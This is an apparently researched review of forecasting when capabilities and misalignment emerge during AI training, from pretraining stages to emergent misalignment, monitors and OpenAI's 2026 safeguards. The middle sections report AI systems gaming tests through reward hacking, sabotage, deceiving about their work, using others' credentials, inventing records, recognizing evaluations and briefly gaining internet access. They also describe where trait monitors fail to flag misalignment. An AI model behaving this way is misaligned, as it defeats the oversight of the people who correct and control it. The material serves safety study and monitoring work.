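Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the split is mostly between models that learned to answer in the required format and models that did not. This experiment does not show a split in knowledge or reasoning, which would be more worrying. The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. They did not appear in the ordinary training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 copies.

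Results on a grammar task were similarly divided. The researchers trained 80 small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit either the correct rule of English or a simpler rule based on word order. When the networks had six layers and the training sentences mostly favoured the correct rule, most scored 100 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored zero. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently.

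A forecast made before such a run can give only a probability. Predicting the individual outcome from the initial weights may be practically impossible if early training is sensitive enough to small changes in them. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this sensitivity in image classifiers. The researchers copied a network, changed the copy's weights by about one part in ten million, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. In one of their networks, a change made before roughly step 2,500 led to a clearly different solution, while later changes had little effect. If language models behave the same way, measuring a run once its outcome has settled is more promising than calculating the outcome from the initial weights.

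Ordinary pretraining looks much more regular. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores on standard tests began to improve around step 1,000 for every size. Measures of how much grammatical and semantic information the models carried also followed nearly the same course at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

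They also divided each run into periods using only statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. A statistical model assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. The average steps at which the runs moved from one state to the next were:

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
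| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

For the four smaller model sizes, the timing of each change had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 3,500 steps in a run of 143,000, so someone who had seen a few of these runs could forecast the timing well for another seed. The timing varied far more in the largest models, by over 20,000 steps for the first three changes.

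The meaning of the dates is less clear. The researchers chose the number of states, so a run that passes through all five in order will always have four changes. Every run also used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that one of their measures of change roughly follows that schedule, so a different schedule might shift the dates. Similar averages also do not mean that the models learned the same things. On individual questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

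Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, lost accuracy. Long before their test scores fell, their weights had entered the third state too soon and never reached the fourth in the usual way. This possible early warning was visible only when the whole run was available for comparison. To predict final performance reliably from an unfinished run, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

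These results probably differ from those of Zhao and colleagues because the tests measure different things. Broad averages on familiar kinds of text vary little, but a model can learn either of two rules that fit its training data equally well.

### The order in which skills appear

Language models may acquire abilities in the same order even when the timing varies. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* with 91 small tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks, for example by turning "write" into "writing" and then putting it in capitals.

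Researchers tracked ten public models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 per cent. Every pair of models learned the tasks in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form and then translation. Harder and combined tasks mostly came last.

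This supports a modest forecast fitted on other runs. The order in which earlier models learned a set of tasks can be used to predict roughly what a new model will learn next, but not at which step. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since anyone would guess that models learn copying before multi-step arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also group the tasks that a model never learns at the end of its ranking, so tasks that every model fails count as agreement.

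The agreement between models also depends on the scoring rule. It dropped substantially when the researchers instead dated each task by when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. They argue that this second definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach most of a very low best score early on. That is reasonable, but it means the models share the order in which they become competent at tasks, which may differ from the order in which they start to improve.

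*Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the task suite to models trained on artificial material, such as formal derivations, before any training on language. This comparison is more demanding than one between models trained on broadly similar text. The paper ranks 17 tasks that it describes as having no clean point of emergence, so the choice of threshold could affect the ranking considerably.

If skills build on one another, seeing a model learn the parts of a task might give early warning that it will learn the whole task. In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues checked, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in 3 they learned it before both. Those 3 cases all involved picking out a word's first letter, which suggests that the test of that part may have been harder than the operation itself. Whatever the reason,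 a warning that required the model to learn both parts first would have come too late in more than a quarter of the cases.

They also predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks. They represented each task with a vector, made by averaging the model's internal activity at the point where it begins its answer. They then predicted a held-out task's accuracy at each step from the accuracies of other tasks at that step, giving the most weight to tasks with similar vectors. The average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the typical error was between 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

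The method fills in one task's missing curve from other tasks' curves measured at the same time, so it gives no lead time. The abstract describes this as predicting the tasks throughout pretraining without evaluating them, which could easily give the wrong impression. The method also needs the held-out task's vector, and the researchers calculated vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a model that cannot yet do the task can't supply one. A real forecast would require taking the vectors from an earlier model, showing that they carry over, and extending the other tasks' curves into the future.

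### Features without a test

All these methods start from a list of abilities. Researchers have begun to work without such a list by tracking when features form. Features are directions in a network's internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a word ending or a topic. To track them, researchers use a crosscoder, a second network that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints. A feature's strength at each checkpoint shows when it formed.

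In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to track features across pretraining snapshots. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They described a statistical phase followed by a feature-formation phase, and traced causal links from features to test performance. Crosscoders give more information about what has formed than the LLC does, because researchers can look at the text that activates each feature.

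The crosscoder used by Ge and colleagues can detect a feature only after it has appeared, because it can learn the feature only from checkpoints that contain it. A dictionary from one finished model could provide a list of features to watch for in the next, but a forecast would require matching features between separate runs, and their study followed features through checkpoints of a single run.

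A feature's importance can also fall and then recover during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of a Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens and estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's performance on grammatical tests. One feature, which detects "man" within words, had 52 per cent of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 1 per cent at the second and 46 per cent at the third, so someone who had seen only the first two checkpoints could reasonably have expected it to stay unimportant.

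## Misaligned behaviour that appears partway through training

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to all sorts of questions after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour far outside their subject. Alignment researchers most want to forecast this kind of transition, and they have now tracked it across checkpoints in several models.

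### Which models become misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model answered that it would end the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Another language model scored the answers for alignment.

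Any fine-tuning can reduce a model's alignment, so Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between the insecure and secure versions. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, two became misaligned with both random seeds, three with one, and seven with neither. The two that did so with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the effect generally increased with model size (correlation of 0.67).

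Size might therefore help to predict before the run whether misalignment will appear, but the training data matter too. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, a model with 8 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 29 per cent after training on subtly wrong professional advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the phenomenon as robust across model families and sizes, and treats why narrow training generalizes so broadly as an open question. A size threshold found by training on insecure code is therefore a poor basis for concluding that smaller models are safe.

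### A learned direction that turns

To see what changes inside a model, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built a very simple version of the experiment in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a weight matrix W is

W + α b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and α is a fixed scale. The list a determines which inputs the addition responds to, and b is the direction it adds to the output. With so few trainable numbers, the researchers could watch a single direction develop. They found that it turned abruptly within a few steps, and they linked this turn to a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

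Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how the measurement works. Let v(t) be the list at step t, and calculate

cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

This is the cosine of the angle between the path into step t and the path out of it, both measured from that step. The cosine is −1 if the list keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. A right-angled turn, such as moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), gives a cosine of 0.

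The formula contains v(t+5), so it can't be calculated until training has run for another five steps. The turn, like a boundary in an LLC curve, is therefore dated from later checkpoints. Turner's team found that the behaviour changed close to the turn, so the turn may give little early warning, even though the delay is only five steps.

The signal also failed to replicate when Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The direction turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar turn appeared in the later phases. Turner's team had also seen a peak in gradient size, but Rao and colleagues saw only one spike, near step 200, which they considered spurious.

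This gives reason to doubt the signal, though the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers describe testing behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which is too coarse to reveal a lead of a few steps. They also compare the turn in the smallest kind of LoRA with misalignment rates from a run that used a larger LoRA.

In another of their results, about 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. A forecast fitted to the first set of runs would have predicted a resistance to misalignment that was really due to the length of the answers.

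### Style first, alignment last

Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured the transition through the model's outputs. They borrowed the term "order parameter" from physics, where it means a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, as magnetization does for a magnet. Their order parameters are plain-English questions about each output, such as how aligned or wordy it is, which they had a language model answer. They also compared the whole distribution of outputs before and after a given training step, and calculated how much of the change each question captured.

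Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later than expected from the peak in the gradient.

That order is more promising for a forecaster than the turning direction, because both the gradient and the style of the answers can be observed during a run. However, these peaks, like a peak in the LLC, can be identified only after they have passed, and Arnold and Lörch's comparison of outputs needs checkpoints from both sides of the transition. A change of style is also a very unspecific warning, because harmless fine-tuning changes a model's style too, often on purpose.

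### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a gap between learning to write insecure code and becoming misaligned, in training runs of about 40 steps. For each run in which misalignment appeared, they found the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than the one trained on secure code. They then measured how much of the coding task the insecure-code model had learned by that checkpoint.

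| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment was detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, which would have kept at least 90 per cent of the task in five of the seven runs. They describe misalignment as a late product of overtraining, but this fits some runs better than others. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs were past their last safe checkpoint after a fifth of the steps.

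The safe step was identified by examining the finished run, so this is detection afterward. Which step is identified also depends on the statistical test, because a small amount of misalignment could be present earlier without reaching significance. In the first DeepSeek run, however, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

Near-completion of the task seems to be an unreliable early warning of misalignment. It preceded misalignment in most of the affected runs, but in one run Qwen3-235B became misaligned with a quarter of the task still to learn. The seven models that never became misaligned went through the same training, and an alarm based on task performance would presumably have gone off for many of them. The timing in one run also doesn't reliably predict the timing in the next. The two Qwen3-235B runs differ only in their seed, yet one remained safe for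 twice as many steps as the other.

Stopping training early requires no forecast if someone tests the model's behaviour at every checkpoint. Early stopping works less well when the training task resembles the unwanted behaviour. When the task was giving harmful medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent untruthfulness from spreading in 67 per cent of cases.

### An alarm that rings on time

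*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* comes closest of the published work to predicting when misaligned behaviour will begin, but its monitor usually goes off at the same checkpoint where the behaviour changes.

Before fine-tuning, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues identify seven directions in the model's internal activity, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They find each direction by giving the model instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and taking the difference in average activity. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction:

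Δs = (h_now − h_start) · d

where h is the average activity and d the direction for one trait. A statistical model, fitted to earlier runs, converts the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. The alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6 per cent.

On three datasets not used to fit it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 checkpoints above the threshold and raised 5 false alarms at the 251 others. An alarm based on the training loss missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. To test further for false alarms, the researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports, using the same questions for both. Harmless training moved some models' activity up to 72 per cent as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor still distinguished the two in nearly all cases.

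All five false alarms on the first three datasets came in runs that later crossed the threshold, so in a sense they were early warnings. But they were rare, and the longest average lead, for one model on one dataset, was only ten steps, or one checkpoint. A monitor that estimates the current rate of misalignment would be expected to give such short leads. Testing whether the monitor can forecast would mean fitting the seven numbers at one step to the rate, say, 20 or 50 steps later and measuring how much accuracy is lost.

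The monitor also depends on calibration runs in which models became misaligned. It missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration runs, and 68 per cent when they also removed the extreme-sports runs. The main version, calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, missed every dangerous checkpoint in one 14-billion-parameter model until they recalibrated it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

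*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a forecast made before the run. They use a similar direction for a trait such as "evil" to flag training data likely to shift the model toward that trait. This predicts how fine-tuning will change the model but not when the change will appear, and it covers only traits that someone has thought to name.

### Reward hacking

All the fine-tuning experiments so far use examples that someone chose for being bad. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever gets a high score, so the model can learn bad behaviour from tasks that look harmless. This usually happens through reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to write a working program may find that it can alter the test that checks the program.

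In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its scores also worsened sharply on tests of other misbehaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Tracking the rate of cheating would therefore have given little or no advance warning of the other misbehaviour, though a rise would have been a good reason to pause training and investigate.

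The researchers could expect the cheating because they had supplied the instructions for it, but their design did not determine the training step at which it would begin or make the wider misalignment inevitable. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment did not develop. A forecaster who had concluded from the first experiment that cheating leads to sabotage would have been largely wrong about the second, which differed mainly by a few lines of instructions.

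This method, called inoculation prompting, may also hide some of the misaligned behaviour it appears to prevent. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent, but carefully targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

### Models that recognize a test

Almost every measurement of misalignment relies on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. That assumption can become less reliable during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognizes it is being tested) rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an OpenAI training run. These two figures don't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

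Evaluation awareness makes checkpoints harder to compare. If a model misbehaves less in tests at the end of a run than at the start, it may have become better behaved or better at spotting tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers therefore can't correct an early-warning curve for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always makes a model look safer than it is. The test scores were still useful for ranking models, because those that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

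### What OpenAI did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, and worse about continuing tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI found these problems by testing the model after it had been trained.

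At the end of that month, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express summarizes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines refer to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

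A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on safeguards meant to work however the model develops, rather than on a forecast of its development. They call for stronger sandboxes (closed computing environments), tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also propose blocking a run from continuing if evaluation awareness exceeds set limits, which requires measuring it during training. The guidelines include steps to shape the model's behaviour, by removing opportunities for reward hacking and penalizing it, but they do not predict when any behaviour will appear.

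OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it restarted training, having halted work on its most capable models after one of them briefly gained internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, after the company had added safeguards and cut off internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

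During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks the number of misalignment flags from step to step and uses it to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. A rising count could give early warning of something worse, but the company describes the tracking as a way to identify behaviours as they emerge. The monitors can count only behaviours they can detect. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that employees using a model built for long tasks had run into failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It now also has AI agents search for unknown problems by varying tasks and watching how a model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. These searches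 add to the list of behaviours to watch for in the next run, and forecasting requires such a list.

OpenAI came nearest to forecasting in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how the model would behave. If the smaller-scale results carry over to the large run, this is a forecast fitted on other runs.

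Whether results from small runs carry over to the full run depends partly on what is made smaller. A shorter run of the same model would miss any behaviour that forms later, and a smaller model might never develop it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, tests on open models below 200 billion parameters would have found misalignment in some runs and missed it in most. But training on harmful advice made even the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in the trait-space study misaligned, so small runs can reveal some problems. A closely related model can also be a poor guide. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on tests where its predecessor had done better.

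## The dispute over a general theory of stages

OpenAI relies on safeguards and small trial runs because nobody can predict how a model will develop. Researchers disagree about whether a general theory could ever allow such predictions. Some look for one in singular learning theory and others in the equations of training, while sceptics doubt that a general theory is possible or even necessary.

### What the founders proposed

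In July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* argued for organizing research around transitions on the grounds that they exist, are easy to find, and probably recur from one network to another, much as every mouse has the same organs. The working hypothesis of the programme's founders, among them Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, was that "enough emerges this way" for transitions to be a useful guide, though they did not claim that everything a network learns forms in transitions. They also conjectured that most of the changes researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory.

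The founders of developmental interpretability promised to detect structural changes during training. At a minimum, they wanted to find out when each change happens, which weights are involved, and how the change fits with what the network already contains. This would show other researchers when and where to look. Even in the ideal scenario, where developers prevent a dangerous structure or abort the run, the founders did not offer to predict when the structure would form. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside catalogue of safety research, lists predicting when dangerous capabilities emerge among the programme's aims, which is more than the founders promised in 2023.

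The claim that transitions are easy to find came from physics. Near a second-order phase transition, some measurable quantities grow without limit. A magnet's fluctuations, for instance, increase as it approaches the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and such growth could serve as an early warning. But Hoogland (2025) explains in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the switches singular learning theory predicts are first-order. These are sudden jumps that need not give such a warning, as with ice, which is still ordinary ice just below its melting point.

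Hoogland also argues that transitions simplify the problem, using a map of how cells in a zebrafish embryo branch into different types. He thinks there are logarithmically fewer transitions than end states. The saving is large if the same few transitions recur in different combinations. For example, three transitions that can each happen or not, independently of the others, give eight possible networks. But if every path has its own transitions, the saving is small. A strictly branching tree with eight end points has seven branchings, although any one cell passes through only three.

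### How the aims changed

The founders announced a research organization, Timaeus, in October 2023. Four months later, it listed among its main uncertainties whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. Its researchers and their collaborators have since studied both examples that motivated the 2023 plan, induction heads and the toy model of superposition, and have developed finer-grained measurement tools.

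*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses one of these, susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. It maps the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues at four checkpoints between steps 900 and 49,900, following the induction circuit and a second structure related to spacing. Wang and Murfet later stunted the spacing structure by changing the training data. The first study detected these structures after they had formed, but it gave researchers a new structure to expect, and to influence, in the next run.

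By February 2025, Timaeus described its aim as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. The predictions Hoogland discussed that September fit this aim, since they concern what would happen if someone retrained a model on slightly different data. The method calculates the effect of a very small change, and he hopes one or two correction terms will extend it to larger ones. Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses suggests this could be difficult, because one of their two datasets changed the LLC in a way they had not intended. Such a prediction can help someone choose between datasets, but it does not give the training step at which anything will form.

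In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus had joined with alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Sequent, an organization since renamed Resolution. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want principled reasons to expect the training to go well. They think singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Knowing when to intervene would require a forecast of timing or at least an early warning, which they so far offer only as a possibility. In November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* still described signalling when and where a mechanism forms as a goal that faced obstacles.

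### Objections to putting transitions at the centre

One reader who reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* doubted that transitions should be the central object of study. The reader argued that singular learning theory might explain why networks generalize whether or not they pass through transitions, and that alignment depends on good behaviour generalizing to new situations. The founders of developmental interpretability seem to have largely accepted this, since their later work starts from data and generalization and treats transitions as one part of the explanation.

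Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation to carry out, so the same reviewer suggested studying a practical random walk instead. The reviewer said the theory still needs a geometric quantity that controls how long this walk takes to settle. The LLC already plays a similar role for the amount of data. With such a quantity, the theory might be able to predict when the preferred solutions will appear, as well as which ones they are. Lakkapragada's attempt to relate waiting times to free energy did not find such a quantity.

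A commenter on the October 2023 post *Announcing Timaeus* objected that an S-shaped loss curve is not evidence of a phase transition, since induction heads might form quickly just because their parts reinforce each other. Murfet replied that sudden changes along a training path differ from sudden changes in the posterior, and that the link between them is not obvious. He said nobody had yet established that sudden changes in the posterior occur in realistic networks, though he was reasonably confident that they do.

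Later work has strengthened the commenter's explanation of induction heads. Zucchet and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues derived waiting times from parts that reinforce each other, without using free energy. A forecaster who accepts that explanation would measure the strength of the learning signal each part receives, while one who relies on the Bayesian account would compare the loss and LLC of the competing solutions.

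The founders thought the strongest criticism was that nobody knew how common transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. Important structures might form gradually, in which case a theory of transitions would miss them. Murfet addressed this in a May 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A large model learns many things at once, so when one structure has stopped improving for a while, the model may still be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, and the total loss keeps falling. Murfet therefore expects most transitions to be confined to some of the weights or some of the data. He mentioned preliminary results in which a model with 160 million parameters had stages similar to those of the 3-million-parameter model, but said it was still unclear whether any of this matters in very large models.

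Local transitions could explain why the loss curve looks smooth, but the reverse can also happen. Barez and colleagues point out that a sudden change in a network's performance does not require a sudden change in any of its components. Suppose a network's support for a memorized answer stays at 8 while its support for the correct answer, x, rises steadily from 0 to 10. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one is

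p = 1/(1 + e^(8 − x))

When x is halfway through its rise, at x = 5, the probability is 0.05. It reaches 0.12 at x = 6 and 0.88 at x = 10. A researcher looking for a component that suddenly changed would not find one. A forecaster could extrapolate x, as with per-token accuracy in the ten-token test. But the example weakens the case for a theory organized around transitions, because the structure formed gradually.

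Another reader worried about the opposite problem, that a detector of transitions would go off all the time. One of the founders thought this unlikely because small transitions are hard to see. He expected researchers to understand the large ones first, such as the start of in-context learning, and then smaller ones as their tools improved. He said this could fail because the changes that matter for alignment might all be small, with no medium-sized ones to help researchers develop the tools they need.

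Research has mostly gone in the order he expected, from an LLC for the whole model to LLCs for single attention heads. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a single added direction, which shows why the worry about small changes is serious.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues also believe in a general theory, which they call learning mechanics, but they expect it to come from the dynamics of training. They compare it to the parts of physics that predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They want accurate average predictions of coarse quantities such as the loss, rather than guarantees about the worst possible data.

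To the objection that decades of work have failed to produce such a theory, Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent and that researchers can now test ideas quickly with experiments. Others object that large language models are too complicated to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but say that partial theories are already useful. For example, under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. Theorists who studied very wide networks derived a different setup rule that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

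That is a successful prediction about large networks, but it concerns a setting rather than a stage. None of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues hope to see solved within a decade is about predicting when a particular ability will form. Several of them would probably have to be solved before such predictions were possible. For example, there is no general solvable model of deep nonlinear networks and no adequate mathematical description of natural data. No theory can reliably calculate in advance how steeply a large model's loss falls as its size, data and computation grow.

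They also make only modest claims about predicting which structures will form. Learning mechanics would be exact but too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so they look to mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks, to identify the features and circuits. They see developmental interpretability as pursuing their own goal with different tools. Kunin, a co-author, has used Alternating Gradient Flows to come closest to predicting both the timing and the structure, but the method covers only networks with one hidden layer.

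Even an accurate theory of training may not save any computation. Simon and colleagues cite 2025 research by Cohen and others on realistic networks trained on all their data at every step. For several optimizers, a smoother equation with a penalty on curvature closely matched the entire course of training. The equation helps explain what the learning rate does. But to find out what it predicts, someone still has to solve it forward from the starting weights, calculating gradients along the way, much as in training.

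### What a forecast has to cost

The only way to learn how some processes end is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible. If training is like this, forecasting it in enough detail to identify an unfamiliar structure would take about as much computation as the training.

Part of this argument can be proved for data chosen to make the forecast fail. Suppose a structure forms only if ten particular texts are in a training set of a million. A forecaster who reads a random one per cent of the set will miss all ten about nine times out of ten. A reliable forecast therefore requires reading nearly the whole set, though this still takes far less computation than training.

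The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that some problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps cannot be solved in substantially fewer. Theorists can make a network's training imitate such a computation by choosing the architecture, starting weights and data, so no method much faster than training itself can forecast every possible run. Forecasts fitted on other runs have a further limit because they are themselves learned from examples. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues cite, implies that no single way of learning generalizes on completely arbitrary data.

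None of this shows that forecasting is hard for ordinary text, which nobody designed to be hard to forecast. Simon and colleagues argue from the no-free-lunch theorem that text, images and sound must share some structure, since one training method works on all three. One example of such structure is the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages. A forecaster could use the same regularities, but nobody has proved or disproved that they are enough to predict an unfamiliar structure with less computation than training the network would take.

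A coarse forecast of timing can take much less computation if the date depends on a few averages. In a deep linear network, for instance, a forecaster can estimate the strength of a pattern from a sample of the data, and a 10 per cent error in that estimate shifts the forecast date by only about 10 per cent. But the forecaster has to find averages that determine the date, because even a coarse question about an arbitrary computation, such as one with a yes-or-no answer, can take as long to answer as the computation takes to run.

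By a rough calculation, the forecast for induction heads took about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train the largest Pythia model that Aoyama and colleagues included. Training computation is approximately proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Counting both in billions, the 29 models they trained for their formula took about 4 units in total, while the Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took about 2,000.

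But induction heads form early. The formula predicts that they emerge in that model at about 0.8 billion tokens, which takes between 5 and 6 units of training. Running the model until the heads appeared would have taken little more training than the forecast did. The formula is worthwhile because people can reuse it for other models, and a forecast of a transition late in training would save far more.

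### Whether prompt detection is enough

A developer who cannot forecast a transition can still save checkpoints often, test each one, and stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong. One of Hoogland's examples supports this approach, although he uses it to argue for more theory. After a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests, decades before physicists had worked out thermodynamics. Engineers can design a safety valve without a theory of exactly when a boiler will burst, but they have to know that the pressure rises first. Researchers have found a comparable warning sign for only a few structures in neural networks.

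The delay in detection has to be short. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint every 100 steps, each test takes as long as 50 training steps, and the developer waits for three bad results in a row to rule out chance. A structure that forms just after one checkpoint could then be in place for almost 350 steps before training stops. That delay is brief in a run of 100,000 steps, but the fine-tuning runs of Schreiber and Goldstein lasted only about 40 steps and would have ended before this schedule detected anything. Testing more often shortens the delay but uses more computation. Acting on a single bad result also shortens it but would stop more runs by mistake.

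Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the structure, but repeating the same training will probably bring it back. To prevent this, the developer has to change the data, the reward or the settings, and doing that well requires knowing what formed and why. The abandoned part of the run shows roughly when the structure forms and which measurements change beforehand, so the developer can use it to make a forecast for the second attempt.

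Detection is enough only if the structure also does no serious harm before anyone notices it. This is a reasonable assumption while a model is only learning to predict text. It is less safe in reinforcement learning with tools, where the model acts as it trains and may gain unplanned internet access, as one of OpenAI's did. Sandboxes and restricted permissions allow more time for detection by limiting what a model can do in the meantime.

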